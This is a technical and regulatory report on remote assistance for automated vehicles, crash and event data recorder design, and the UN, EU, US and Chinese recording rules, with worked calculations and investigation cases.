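| May Mobility | Approve or suggest choices outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour | No |
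| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | No |
| Waymo | Answer questions or suggest a path | A special team can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph. Waymo had used this only in training |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, nudge the car a short distance or restart its systems | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph |

As a last resort, Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely, although the company lists this as a remote-assistance function. Waymo's staff influence a car's path less directly, according to a company explainer quoted by The Autopian. They can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path.

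None of the seven companies would disclose how often its staff intervene, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Motional said that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, but these percentages don't show how many interactions there were.

Waymo's staffing figures set a rough upper limit on remote-assistance time per trip. Waymo reported in its reply that it has about 70 remote-assistance workers on duty at any time and provides more than 400,000 paid trips a week. Seventy people around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, or at most about 106 seconds per trip. The real average must be lower, because staff also wait between requests and do other tasks, such as checking whether a car is clean. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests by themselves before anyone answers.

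### What a delay can do

Companies usually report network latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the worker. Waymo's median is 150 milliseconds each way for staff in the United States and 250 for those in the Philippines. Motional's is 300 milliseconds from the car to the worker and 80 back. Markey's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but says that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous latency for remote assistance.

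For assistance, the age of the information when the car acts is more important:

age = time for the video to arrive + time to decide + time for the answer to return

If the worker takes five seconds to decide and the signal takes 250 milliseconds each way, the car acts on a scene that is 5.5 seconds old. Cutting the latency to 150 milliseconds each way reduces the delay only to 5.3 seconds. In 5.5 seconds, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 7.7 metres, more than the width of two traffic lanes.

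The car has to check a remote worker's answer against the current scene, which may have changed since the worker saw it. Waymo describes a case in which a car held back from a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. May Mobility's system blocks expired commands. An interface could help by showing the worker how old the image is and warning them when something in the scene has changed.

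### What a leading question can do

In January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker answered "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still out, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

The question asks two things at once: whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on. "No" could therefore mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. NTSB doesn't call the question leading, but if yes and no are the only options, a worker who can't see the signals can't answer accurately. A safer interface would ask separately what the vehicle is, whether its red lights are flashing and whether its stop arms are out. It would offer "can't tell" as an answer to each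 question and keep the car stopped unless the answers were clear.

Markey's office argues that this incident casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The final check works best when the car's own sensors contradict the advice, as they did with the cyclist. It offers much less protection against a wrong answer about what a signal means, since the car may have requested help because its software couldn't interpret the signal.

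Asking a worker to approve a plan can be leading too. Someone who sees one proposed path and an accept button may look for reasons to agree. Asking the worker to describe the obstruction before showing them the plan would reduce this risk but take longer.

A remote worker's view of the scene is particularly important after a crash. The NTSB reports that when a Waymo car hit a student, a worker in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. Before moving a car, a worker has to know where the injured person is, but outside cameras may not show someone lying close to the car or under it.

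### Signals for people outside the car

Pedestrians can't make eye contact with a driver if the driver's seat is empty. A marker lamp, usually turquoise, shows other road users that the automated driving system is on. Mercedes-Benz received permission in 2023 to use such lamps in California and Nevada. External displays use text, symbols or strips of light to show what the car is about to do.

In their review, Tekkesinoglu and colleagues write that knowing a car is driving itself could help pedestrians predict how it will behave. They add that a display could replace the gestures drivers use at crossings and junctions without traffic lights. But much of this research took place online or in simulated environments, and they conclude that it is still unknown how vehicles should communicate in critical situations.

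Some evidence also suggests that people rely mostly on other cues. One study in the review found that a vehicle's speed and distance influenced cyclists' trust in it the most. Another found that pedestrians generally trusted automated vehicles more at crossings with traffic lights.

A marker lamp could encourage risky behaviour if people assume that automated cars always stop. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 5 metres per second squared still needs about 19 metres to stop.

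Displays that tell pedestrians what to do can endanger them. If a car stops for a pedestrian and displays "walk", others nearby can also read the message, including a child across the road, and a vehicle in the next lane might not stop. "Stopping" is a safer message because it describes only what the car is doing, but it could still mislead the pedestrian if the display malfunctioned. Braking early enough for the pedestrian to notice avoids most of these problems, though it doesn't show whether anyone is at the wheel.

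## Deciding what the vehicle records and when

Messages on a passenger's screen disappear within seconds, so a crash investigator needs a log. Its contents depend on choices engineers made long before the crash. They select the signals to record and design the system to put them on a common clock, note which software and map the car is using, and hold the latest data in memory. They also decide which events should make the recorder save that data.

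### Choosing the signals

A sensible way to select signals is to list the questions an investigator will ask and check that the log would contain the data to answer each one. To show whether the automation was on, the log needs every change of mode, with its time and cause, because a single on/off value isn't enough. Between 2022 and 2024, NHTSA examined crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, in investigation EA22-002. In 55 of the crashes covered by NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the driver seems to have accidentally switched off automatic steering by turning the wheel, while the adaptive cruise control stayed on. Forty-three of those crashes happened less than five seconds later. A recorder that stored only the state at impact would show automatic steering as off, as if the driver had been steering all along.

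The log needs separate signals for commands and their results. If it records only the car's deceleration, weak braking could mean either that the software commanded too little or that the brakes delivered less than commanded. The log also needs the messages to and from remote staff, including the exact question the car sent.

Engineers also have to record whether each sensor was working. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder to continuously store sensor data and relevant internal states. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (2024), Winfield, Webb and colleagues tested such a recorder in a staged warehouse accident. A volunteer wore a powered exoskeleton whose black box stored 12 values once a second. Two investigators who didn't know the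 script then interviewed the witnesses and read the log.

One character accused the wearer of pushing him. The log showed no arm movement at the time, which suggested that the wearer hadn't, but a fault had kept the muscle-sensor readings out of the log, so the investigators couldn't be confident. Later, when a box fell on the wearer, every value in the log dropped to zero, which was clear evidence of a power failure.

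The black box could show the power failure because it stored its data on a separate laptop. A recorder that shared the exoskeleton's power supply would have stopped too. A car's recorder therefore needs backup power. Its log should also have a distinct code for "no reading", because zero can be a real reading from a motor at rest.

### How often to sample

At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a vehicle moves this far between two log entries:

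30 ÷ 2 = 15 m at 2 Hz (two samples a second)

30 ÷ 10 = 3 m at 10 Hz

With the longer gap, the log misses decisions as well as movement. A planner that revises its path ten times a second makes four decisions between consecutive entries of a 2 Hz log. If the software classifies a pedestrian as a signpost for 0.2 seconds, that log may not record it.

Robots that move slowly can record much less. The draft standard in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) suggests storing motor and short-range sensor values every two seconds and a camera image every ten. At 30 metres per second, a car would travel 60 metres between motor readings and 300 metres between images. In an American field trial of connected vehicles that Salako and Muhammad cite as a precedent, researchers continuously recorded vehicle data at 10 Hz with synchronised video.

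Different signals need different recording rates. A takeover request needs one entry when it starts and one when it ends, while wheel speeds need many entries per second. The black box in *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (2022) uses a configuration file that lists each data source on the robot, since the sources differ in format and frequency.

Salako and Muhammad would ideally log every decision a safety monitor makes, together with the inputs it had at that moment. In their example, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions and four mistakes, but the log doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed dangers. An assessor who tries to use this data conservatively may still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions about the monitor.

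### Putting everything on one clock

An automated car contains several computers, each with its own clock. Suppose the perception computer detects a pedestrian at 10.00 seconds and the brake controller receives a command at 10.15. If the brake controller's clock is 0.2 seconds behind, the log shows the command arriving at 9.95, before the detection. An engineer could wrongly conclude that a backup system had applied the brakes.

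The usual remedy is to distribute one time signal to all the computers and to timestamp data as close to the sensor as possible. A camera image may wait in a queue before the recorder writes it to disk. If the recorder timestamps the image only then, a delay of a tenth of a second misplaces a car travelling at 30 metres per second by three metres. The robot sensor rig in *Boxi* (2025) uses a customised operating-system kernel partly to get accurate timestamps.

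The draft black box standard requires two timestamps in every robot data record, one from the recorder and one from the robot, so that an investigator can work out the difference between the two clocks. An error in its worked example shows why a log also needs sequence numbers. A command to run appears between entries stamped 08:40:38 and 08:40:40 but is stamped 08:40:27.1, the same time as an earlier command to halt. If the log were sorted by time alone, the two commands would seem to have arrived together.

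Civil time sometimes jumps because timekeepers add leap seconds. The UN telecoms agency's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (ITU, 2022) avoids this by counting milliseconds of atomic time from the start of 2004. By 2022 that count was five seconds ahead of civil time. Anyone comparing such a log with security camera footage has to allow for the difference, because a vehicle moving at 30 metres per second travels 150 metres in that time.

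### Recording the software and map versions

Rerunning a crash recording on the wrong software doesn't test the system that was driving. The log should therefore identify the driving software, every learned model, the map, the sensor calibration and any settings that affect driving. It can store identifiers instead of full copies of items such as the map, as long as the company keeps every version they refer to.

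The draft black box standard makes the robot's version number optional, which is too lax for cars whose makers change the software remotely. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded its investigation of crashes in glare, fog and similar conditions involving Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable driver-assistance system. The system is supposed to detect when its cameras can't see well and warn the driver. Tesla had developed an update to that function and calculated that it might have affected three of the nine crashes the agency had identified. But according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the agency didn't yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Investigators need to sort the crashes by software version before they can judge whether an update worked.

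### A buffer that overwrites itself

Nobody knows in advance which seconds will matter, so the recorder has to store data before anything goes wrong. It does this with a ring buffer, which in the draft black box standard has room for a fixed number of records, n. After writing record n, the recorder overwrites record 1 and continues from there, so the buffer always holds the latest n records. At 10 Hz, a 30-second buffer must hold 300 values for each signal.

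When something triggers the recorder, it copies the buffered data from before the event to permanent storage and keeps recording for a few seconds. It also needs spare storage in case the car hits something else moments later.

The Autopilot investigation offers some evidence on how far back the saved data should reach. For 109 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit something in its path, NHTSA could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver before impact.

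| Hazard visible for | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |

A log that began five seconds before impact would have missed the moment the hazard came into view in 59 of these 109 crashes, and one that began ten seconds before would have missed it in 19. These times are based on when a person could have seen the hazard in crashes of a Level 2 system, and a robotaxi's sensors may detect a hazard earlier or later. Even so, five seconds looks too short to show when the car should first have reacted.

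Suppose the designers save ten seconds before the event and four seconds after it, and the car has eight cameras with 1920 × 1080 pixels each. At ten frames a second and 1.5 bytes a pixel, a common format for uncompressed video, the sizes are:

| Data | Calculation for 14 seconds | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed video | 8 × 1920 × 1080 × 1.5 × 10 × 14 bytes | 3.5 GB |
| Video compressed 50:1 | 3.5 GB ÷ 50 | 70 MB |
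| 200 signals of four bytes at 10 Hz | 200 × 4 × 10 × 14 bytes | 112 kB |

Even after compression, the video takes up more than 600 times as much space as the signals. The car in the example would produce 249 MB of video a second uncompressed and 5 MB compressed. *Boxi*, a real rig, falls between these figures, producing about 25 GB in ten minutes, or 42 MB a second, mostly from its cameras.

At these rates the signals take up 29 MB an hour, so a car can easily keep them for a whole day, even if no event triggers a recording. Compressed video takes up 18 GB an hour, so it makes sense to keep most of it only around events. Heavy compression discards fine detail, so perception software may classify a distant pedestrian differently in the compressed image than in the original.

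ITU's protocol stores the list of detected objects instead of raw sensor data. The list is small enough to record continuously, but it omits whatever the car failed to detect.

### What should trigger the recorder

Airbag deployment is a convenient trigger because the car already detects it reliably, but it is rare. Using national crash data for 2021, NHTSA found that only 18% of police-reported crashes in the United States included one.

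Tesla mostly received crash data from its cars only when a pyrotechnic device had fired. These devices include seat-belt tensioners and the mechanism that lifts the bonnet to protect a pedestrian, so Tesla's coverage may have been somewhat better than 18%, but many minor crashes never reach the police. Tesla also typically publishes its crash rates as miles driven per pyrotechnic deployment, so its choice of trigger also affects its safety statistics.

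Some types of crashes rarely trigger an airbag. In April 2026 NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Actually Smart Summon, which brings a parked car to its owner. Electrek reported that the agency had counted 97 crashes, almost all involving only minor property damage.

A recorder can react to lighter contact by measuring sudden changes in speed. SAE's data logger for automated driving systems starts recording if the car's forward speed changes by more than 0.5 mph (0.22 metres per second) within 20 milliseconds, or its sideways speed by the same amount within 5 milliseconds. The forward threshold is an average of about 1.1 g, slightly more than hard braking on a dry road, and the sideways one is about 4.5 g. The *Minimum Dataset Specification* from TRL, a British transport research company, warns that such thresholds could miss even some fatal crashes.

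A collision with a pedestrian shows how that can happen. Suppose a 2,000 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a 70 kg pedestrian without braking. Even if the collision brings the pedestrian up to the car's speed, the car slows by only

10 × 70 ÷ 2,070 = 0.34 m/s

If this takes a tenth of a second, the car slows by about 0.07 metres per second in 20 milliseconds, less than a third of the threshold. SAE's logger therefore has a separate trigger for pedestrian impacts, which only works if the car has a sensor that detects them. A lower speed threshold would catch more of these impacts, but also more potholes and kerbs. The logger also has triggers for rollovers and for events the maker defines, such as the anti-lock brakes activating.

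Hard braking can reveal a near miss. Tesla's Safety Score, a rating for drivers, includes a measure of braking above 0.3 g, or 2.9 metres per second squared. In the example of the woman at the crossing, a car that waited one second before braking would need 3.7 metres per second squared and would trigger a recorder set to 0.3 g, but a car that braked immediately would need only 2.4 and would not. A car that never detected her wouldn't brake at all, so the most serious failure would go unrecorded unless the car hit her and a crash trigger worked.

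Braking triggers are good at catching unnecessary braking. NHTSA received complaints about Teslas that slowed suddenly at higher speeds with no vehicle or obstacle ahead in their lane. A braking trigger saves such an event if the car slows hard enough, even when nobody hits the car from behind and sets off a crash trigger.

A trigger based on time to collision (distance divided by closing speed) can catch a near miss before anyone brakes, but a simple threshold also catches ordinary driving. Suppose a car brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, and stops three metres behind a queue. When it has slowed to 3.5 metres per second, it is six metres from the last car, and the time to collision is

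6 ÷ 3.5 = 1.7 s

A two-second trigger would therefore save every stop of this kind. TRL also reports that forward-collision warnings often misfire on narrow, twisting roads and that very short gaps are common where traffic merges.

| Trigger | What it misses | What it captures by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Airbag deployment | Most minor crashes, many collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, all near misses | Very little |
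| Lower-force contact | Soft contact with a person, all near misses | Potholes, kerbs |
| Hard braking | Cases in which the car should have braked and didn't | Firm but routine stops in busy traffic |
| Short time to collision | Any object that perception failed to detect | Queues, merging traffic, parked cars on bends |

Both near-miss triggers depend on the system under investigation, because hard braking requires the car to have reacted and time to collision requires it to have detected the object. A trigger for late detection can reduce this weakness. If a pedestrian first appears in the object list 15 metres ahead on a clear, straight road, the recorder should save the scene, because the perception system should have detected that person much earlier. Designers can also add triggers for braking by a backup system, a takeover request, a call to remote staff and a passenger pressing the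 stop button.

Low thresholds usually make sense. With the figures above, 20 unnecessary recordings a day would take up only 1.4 GB per car, while data the car doesn't save is lost for good. The number of recordings people can review is a harder limit than storage, but software can sort them later, using stricter thresholds than the car did.

### Saving the interval and sending it

The recorder should first write the interval to storage inside the car, because the connection may fail. At an upload speed of ten megabits a second, the 112 kB of signals takes about a tenth of a second to send and the 70 MB of compressed video takes almost a minute, so a damaged car should send the signals first.

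Tesla's cars could report a crash to the company only if they had a mobile connection and the antenna survived. NHTSA found crashes with Autopilot engaged that the cars had not reported. Tesla was still better at detecting crashes than most of its competitors, which relied mainly on customers filing claims.

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes the agency's review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. The agency set aside 489 of them, for reasons that included too little data to make an assessment and another vehicle being at fault. The more detailed breakdown lists 131 crashes as indeterminate, four of them fatal. For some of the later crashes, the agency had no video or data logs, so it estimated its confidence from Tesla's description of what material existed.

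A saved recording also needs labels so that it can be found later. In the 2026 investigation of crashes in poor visibility, Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with the system engaged. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. A recorder can prevent much of this by attaching the driving mode, trigger type and software version to each file when saving it.

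### How much of the reasoning gets recorded

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argues that if the ethical black box proposed by Winfield and Jirotka recorded the internal states of a robot's ethical reasoning, an investigator could discover "exactly why" the robot had decided wrongly. That is plausible for a robot that follows written rules, since the log can show which rule applied. But a neural network has no such rules to log, and storing all its internal numbers would not by itself explain why the car turned left.

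Engineers have built more modest versions. In Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021), Winfield designs a black box for the e-puck, a small robot with two motors and eight infrared sensors. The box stores the motor and sensor values, the battery level and a code for the current decision. Winfield suggests an entry could combine the code for "turn left", an angle of 40 degrees and the reason "avoid obstacle right". Winfield's team had tested several such boxes, including one for another robot, MIRO, by the time it published the draft standard (Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box*, 2022).

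In that draft, data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording can't disturb the robot. The decision code and the text that gives the reason are both optional, so a recorder could comply with the draft without storing either. *AUDITA* (2026) presents a successor for systems in which several autonomous agents act together, and adds a method for attributing causes after an incident.

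The technical standards for road vehicles concentrate on behaviour.

| Design | What it records | Reasons for decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Draft ethical black box | Motors, sensors, optional images and decision codes | Optional text |
| SAE data logger | Location, heading, requested braking and steering, annotated images | No separate field |
| ITU protocol | The vehicle's motion and the positions of other road users | None |
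| IEEE 1616.1 | "Timestamped flags" and other data for Levels 3 to 5 | Not part of its stated scope |
| Digital Commentary Driving | Perceptions, decisions, reactions and feedback | Partly, through the perceptions that precede each decision |

SAE's images are more informative than ordinary video. According to TRL, they cover the five seconds before the trigger, at four images a second, and are marked with the traffic-light status and the movement of each identified object. An investigator could use them to discover that the car had classified a red light as green. But TRL points out that, apart from an emergency stop, the logger has no field for the automation switching on or off.

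ITU's protocol covers only outputs and outcomes, so that it works with any software design and protects makers' trade secrets. Its "cause codes" describe traffic events, such as an accident involving a lorry or ice on the road, not why the car did something. Many fields are optional, including an object's class and speed, so a maker could supply little more than the time and position of each object.

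The protocol matches what people told ITU they wanted. In ITU's 2020 consultation on the Molly problem, 96% of respondents expected the software to recall whether it had detected the girl, and 88% expected similar recall for near misses. The questions covered what the software detected and did, and when, but not why. ITU had planned practical demonstrations of the protocol, but its companion report (2022) describes three existing test sites instead. ITU's work programme lists the protocol as still under study.

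IEEE 1616.1 defines the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), the recorder that shows when the automated driving system was in control. According to IEEE's scope statement, the recorder's data consists of timestamped flags. A flag can show when the car requested a takeover, but it doesn't contain the forecast or cost that led to the request. The standard also covers protection of the car's diagnostic port and security guidelines for recorders that store data in the cloud (IEEE, 2023).

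Digital Commentary Driving, proposed in 2021 by BSI, the British standards body, comes closest to recording a vehicle's reasons. The car would continuously record what it perceived and decided. RoadSafe's *CAV safety benchmarking report* (2021) compares this to learner drivers saying aloud what they notice on the road. In both cases, the commentary is useful only if it accurately reflects what the driver or car perceived and decided.

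A safer approach is to log the numbers that produced the decision and leave the sentence to be written later. For a planner that scores its options, this takes surprisingly little space. Suppose it considers 50 paths ten times a second and stores three cost terms and a total for each:

50 × 4 × 4 bytes × 10 × 14 = 112 kB

That is the same size as the 200 signals in the earlier example. Storing the paths themselves, with 64 points each and two coordinates per point, adds 3.6 MB, about a twentieth of the size of the compressed video. The vehicle needs to store the weights in the cost formula only when they change.

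For an end-to-end model that doesn't score options, the log should instead contain the exact inputs, the model version and the starting value of any random-number generator. An engineer can then try to reproduce the decision and rerun the model with the suspected reason removed.

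## Meeting the legal recording requirements

The law requires much less data than an engineer needs to trace a decision. Most rules require a record of who was driving and what the vehicle did around the time of a crash. Carmakers comply by using two kinds of recorder. The event data recorder (EDR) captures the physics of a crash, and the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) records what the automated driving system was doing. The newest rules also require the DSSAD to store sensor data and images.

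A DSSAD entry can determine who is liable for a crash. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) explains that in Great Britain, if the record confirms that the ADS was in control, the manufacturer or another "authorised self-driving entity" would be legally liable instead of the person in the driver's seat.

The table compares the main rules as they stand in early December 2026.

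| Rule | Status | Time-stamped entries | Data over an interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 160 (EDR) | In force | None | Speed, driver inputs and crash forces, for a few seconds around a crash |
| US Part 563 (EDR) | In force, with longer recordings from September 2028 | None | 5 seconds before a crash at 2 Hz, rising to 20 seconds at 10 Hz |
| UN Regulation 157 (motorway lane keeping) | In force | System on and off, takeover requests and their causes, emergency and minimum risk manoeuvres, collisions, failures | None beyond the EDR |
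| EU Regulation 2022/1426 (fully automated vehicles) | In force, amended March 2026 | 17 kinds, including messages to and from remote staff | None beyond the EDR |
| UN Regulation 185 (all ADS) | Voted through in June 2026, due in force about January 30, 2027 | System on and off, leaving the permitted operating conditions, fallback responses | Vehicle motion, sensor information, and images from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 after |
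| Global Technical Regulation 26 (all ADS) | Agreed in June 2026, binding only through national law | As Regulation 185 | As Regulation 185 |
| China's GB 44497-2024 | Mandatory since January 2026 | State of the ADS | Driving data around a collision |

### Crash recorders

The version of Regulation 160 on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, defines an event as a crash that passes a trigger threshold or sets off a restraint that can fire only once, such as an airbag. The recorder stores data on how the vehicle moved before and during the event, but no sound or video.

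According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 1 to the 02 series of amendments* (2026), the regulation also leaves out the vehicle's identification number, its location, the date and time, and anything about the user. This protects drivers' privacy, but investigators have to establish by other means that the data come from the crash they are investigating and not an earlier one. The same proposal would adapt the regulation to vehicles that an ADS drives some or all of the time. If such a vehicle has no pedals or steering wheel, a recorder of their movements has little to store.

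American law doesn't require carmakers to install an EDR. Part 563 of the federal vehicle rules only sets minimum contents for the recorders they choose to install, which for years meant five seconds of data before the crash at two samples a second. In December 2024, NHTSA raised this to 20 seconds at ten samples a second, or about 200 readings of each signal instead of about ten. Five seconds can show whether the driver braked just before the crash, but the longer recording can also show whether the car slowed for a stop sign, because it can cover most of the approach to a junction.

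A second rule, dated May 2026, phases in the change from September 2028 to September 2031, so investigators will still be reading five-second recordings from fairly new cars in the early 2030s. This matters because in more than half of the Autopilot crashes that NHTSA could time, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact.

Even the longer recording won't show who was driving, because Part 563 doesn't require a field for whether automation was on. *A Model for the Design of Automated Vehicle Event Data Recorders* argues more broadly that existing rules, including Part 563 and Regulation 160, lack the detailed design requirements that automated vehicles at Levels 1 to 5 need.

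The United States has no federal equivalent of the DSSAD, although companies must report certain crashes. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on ADS, and its proposed topics include how companies capture, report and govern data. The comment period is scheduled to close on July 31, 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, but NHTSA may extend it.

### Recording who was driving

Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 lane keeping on motorways, requires a log entry whenever the system turns on or off. When it turns off, the entry must also record how, such as by the driver pressing the button, turning the wheel, or braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. Coding the cause makes it much easier to identify drivers who switched off the steering by accident, as some users of Autopilot (which the regulation doesn't cover) seem to have done.

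The log must also record the cause of each takeover request, such as a planned event, an unplanned event, a system failure or a driver who is no longer available. These codes explain only why the car requested a takeover, and not, for example, why it changed lane ten seconds earlier.

The EU has a separate law for vehicles that need no driver at all. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers robotaxis and shuttles in a predefined area, vehicles on a fixed route between two hubs, and cars that park themselves. Its 17 occurrences fall into a few groups:

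- the ADS turning on or off
- a request to a remote operator, and the operator's input
- the start and end of an emergency operation
- a detected collision, and the signal that triggers the EDR
- the start of a minimum risk manoeuvre, and the safe stop that ends it
- a failure of the ADS or of the vehicle
- lane changes and lane crossings, most of which the car has to store only if they happen within 30 seconds before an emergency, a collision, an aborted lane change or an EDR trigger

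Each entry must contain the type of occurrence, the date, the time, the GPS position and the "reason for the occurrence, as appropriate". The software version must also be identifiable. Timestamps only have to be accurate to within one second, but if several entries share one, the record must show their order. Otherwise, if a car started braking and hit someone within the same second, nobody could tell which happened first.

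If a crash triggers the EDR, an investigator can read the ADS entries from the previous 30 seconds along with the crash data, through the car's standard diagnostic port. To protect privacy, that combined download replaces dates and times with the number of seconds before the trigger. For a driverless shuttle that hits the woman at the crossing, it might look like this, with invented times:

| Seconds before the EDR trigger | Entry |
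|---|---|
| 14.0 | Request to the remote operator |
| 9.0 | Input from the remote operator |
| 1.0 | Start of emergency operation |
| 0.1 | Detected collision |
| 0.0 | EDR trigger |

The entries show that the shuttle was driving itself, received an answer from a remote operator eight seconds before the emergency, and started its emergency response about a second before it hit her. They don't show when it first detected her, whether it classified her as a pedestrian, or what question the operator answered. In the Austin school bus case, a log like this would show that the car asked a question and a worker replied, but it might omit the question's ambiguous wording, which may have caused the error. The "reason" field might help, but the regulation doesn't specify how detailed the reason must be.

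A footnote recommends enough memory for 2,500 timestamps, which is meant to cover six months of use. That is about 14 a day, which seems plenty for a private car that parks itself. A robotaxi that records 50 a day would fill the same memory in 50 days. It could then start overwriting the oldest entries, unless another law required it to keep the data longer.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation in March 2026, mainly to open up automated valet parking. Until then, makers could register at most 1,500 vehicles of a type per year in the EU. The amendment adds the technical requirements for lifting that limit for valet parking, including a top speed of 30 km/h, and leaves the list of 17 occurrences unchanged. The list is arguably more useful in a parking garage than an EDR. A car that scrapes a pillar at walking pace probably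 won't trigger its EDR, but if it detects the collision, it has to log the time, the place and the software version.

### How far the AI Act's logging duty reaches

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act also requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Software that drives a car through a city seems to fall into this high-risk category.

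But Article 12 doesn't apply directly to type-approved vehicles, which are models that an authority has checked and approved for sale. Article 2(2) exempts AI in products covered by certain existing laws, including the EU's main vehicle-approval and vehicle-safety regulations, from nearly all of the Act. The main remaining provision requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including logging, into account when it writes technical rules under those laws for AI that serves as a safety component.

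The Commission issued Regulation 2022/1426 under Article 11(2) of the vehicle-safety regulation, and the AI Act attaches its instruction to that same provision. A future change to the list of 17 occurrences could therefore extend the logging duty to robotaxis, but none has done so yet. The instruction began to apply on August 2, 2026, five months after the valet-parking amendment. Its wording, "take into account", leaves the Commission free to decide that the existing entries are enough.

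The Act originally set August 2, 2027 as the start of its duties for AI in regulated products, and the EU has since moved to postpone them to August 2028. Neither of these dates, which are the ones companies usually discuss, starts a direct logging duty for type-approved cars. The Act separately lists AI systems used as safety components in managing road traffic as high-risk. If a city's traffic-control system and a robotaxi both contributed to a crash, Article 12 would therefore apply directly only to the traffic-control system.

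### Regulation 185 and its global twin

Regulation 185 covers every kind of ADS, from motorway systems to robotaxis and driverless trucks. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on July 30, 2026, and under the treaty it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It would enter into force on the day of its adoption, about January 30, 2027. News reports had already called it adopted after the June 2026 vote in Geneva, and UN News (2026) expected it to enter into force in roughly a month. *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from CLEPA, which represents European car-parts suppliers, gave a much closer estimate of late 2026 or early 2027.

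The official text is UN document ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/137. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* notes that the data-recording specifications changed between the advance copy circulated in April 2026 and the June vote, so a maker shouldn't design a recorder from that copy.

Global Technical Regulation 26 has closely related content but belongs to a different treaty, whose members include the United States and China. It doesn't bind carmakers until a country writes it into its own law. To inform the American position, NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the draft, including on how it might relate to future domestic rules. China has moved faster, and its recorder standard, GB 44497-2024, took effect on January 1, 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Chinese representative also described a national ADS regulation based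 on the global draft, with additional and more detailed provisions.

Both UN texts rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than older vehicle rules do, and more on the maker's safety case (its documented argument that the system is safe) and on monitoring after sale. This makes the recorder more important, because regulators need evidence from the road to check the maker's claims.

The recording provisions began as guidance, which UN members endorsed in June 2025. By January 2026, the drafters had moved them into Annex 8 of Regulation 185 and Annex 6 of the global regulation (GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA*). The time-stamped entries cover events such as the ADS being activated or deactivated, leaving the conditions it is designed for, or making a fallback response like a safe stop. For a triggering event such as a collision, the records also include time-series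 data on how the vehicle moved and what its sensors detected (GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*).

Images were one of the last items settled. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a correction of April 16, 2026, that made them mandatory from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it. This is probably the most useful addition in the regulation, because images can show investigators a person the car never detected. But seven seconds is short for a failed takeover. If the driver ignores a request for ten seconds and the car is then hit, the images miss the start of the request. A time-stamped entry can show when the request began, but not what was happening on the road.

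A list of detected objects is still necessary, because an image can't show how the software interpreted the scene. In February 2026 the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK proposed changes concerning "detected objects" and the precision of the data (GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026)). If a recorder rounds a pedestrian's position to the nearest metre, an investigator may not be able to tell whether the software placed her on the kerb or in the road.

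The recorded data must be readily available through an interface that follows a public standard, whether they are stored in the vehicle or on a server. If the vehicle has controls for a human driver, its display must also show when the feature was activated and deactivated, though data-protection rules may restrict who can see the timestamps (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*). A driver who claims after a crash that the ADS was on could then point to the display as evidence.

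The recording provisions in the older Regulation 157 may lag behind the new ones. In January 2026 Sweden's representative asked whether they would be brought into line. Until they are, a Level 3 car approved under Regulation 157 can have a much less detailed record than one approved under Regulation 185, even on the same motorway.

### The British study behind the data list

Britain's Department for Transport commissioned TRL, the transport research company, to advise on what the DSSAD should store, and submitted the results to the UN working group. According to Chen and Hynd, the team listed the data available in an automated vehicle, then asked TRL's crash investigators to sort them into "must haves" and "nice to haves". The team drafted a specification for each priority item, trying to balance investigators' needs against the recording burden on carmakers, and compared each specification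 with existing standards to check that it was feasible. They also worked through plausible incidents to show why each item was necessary.

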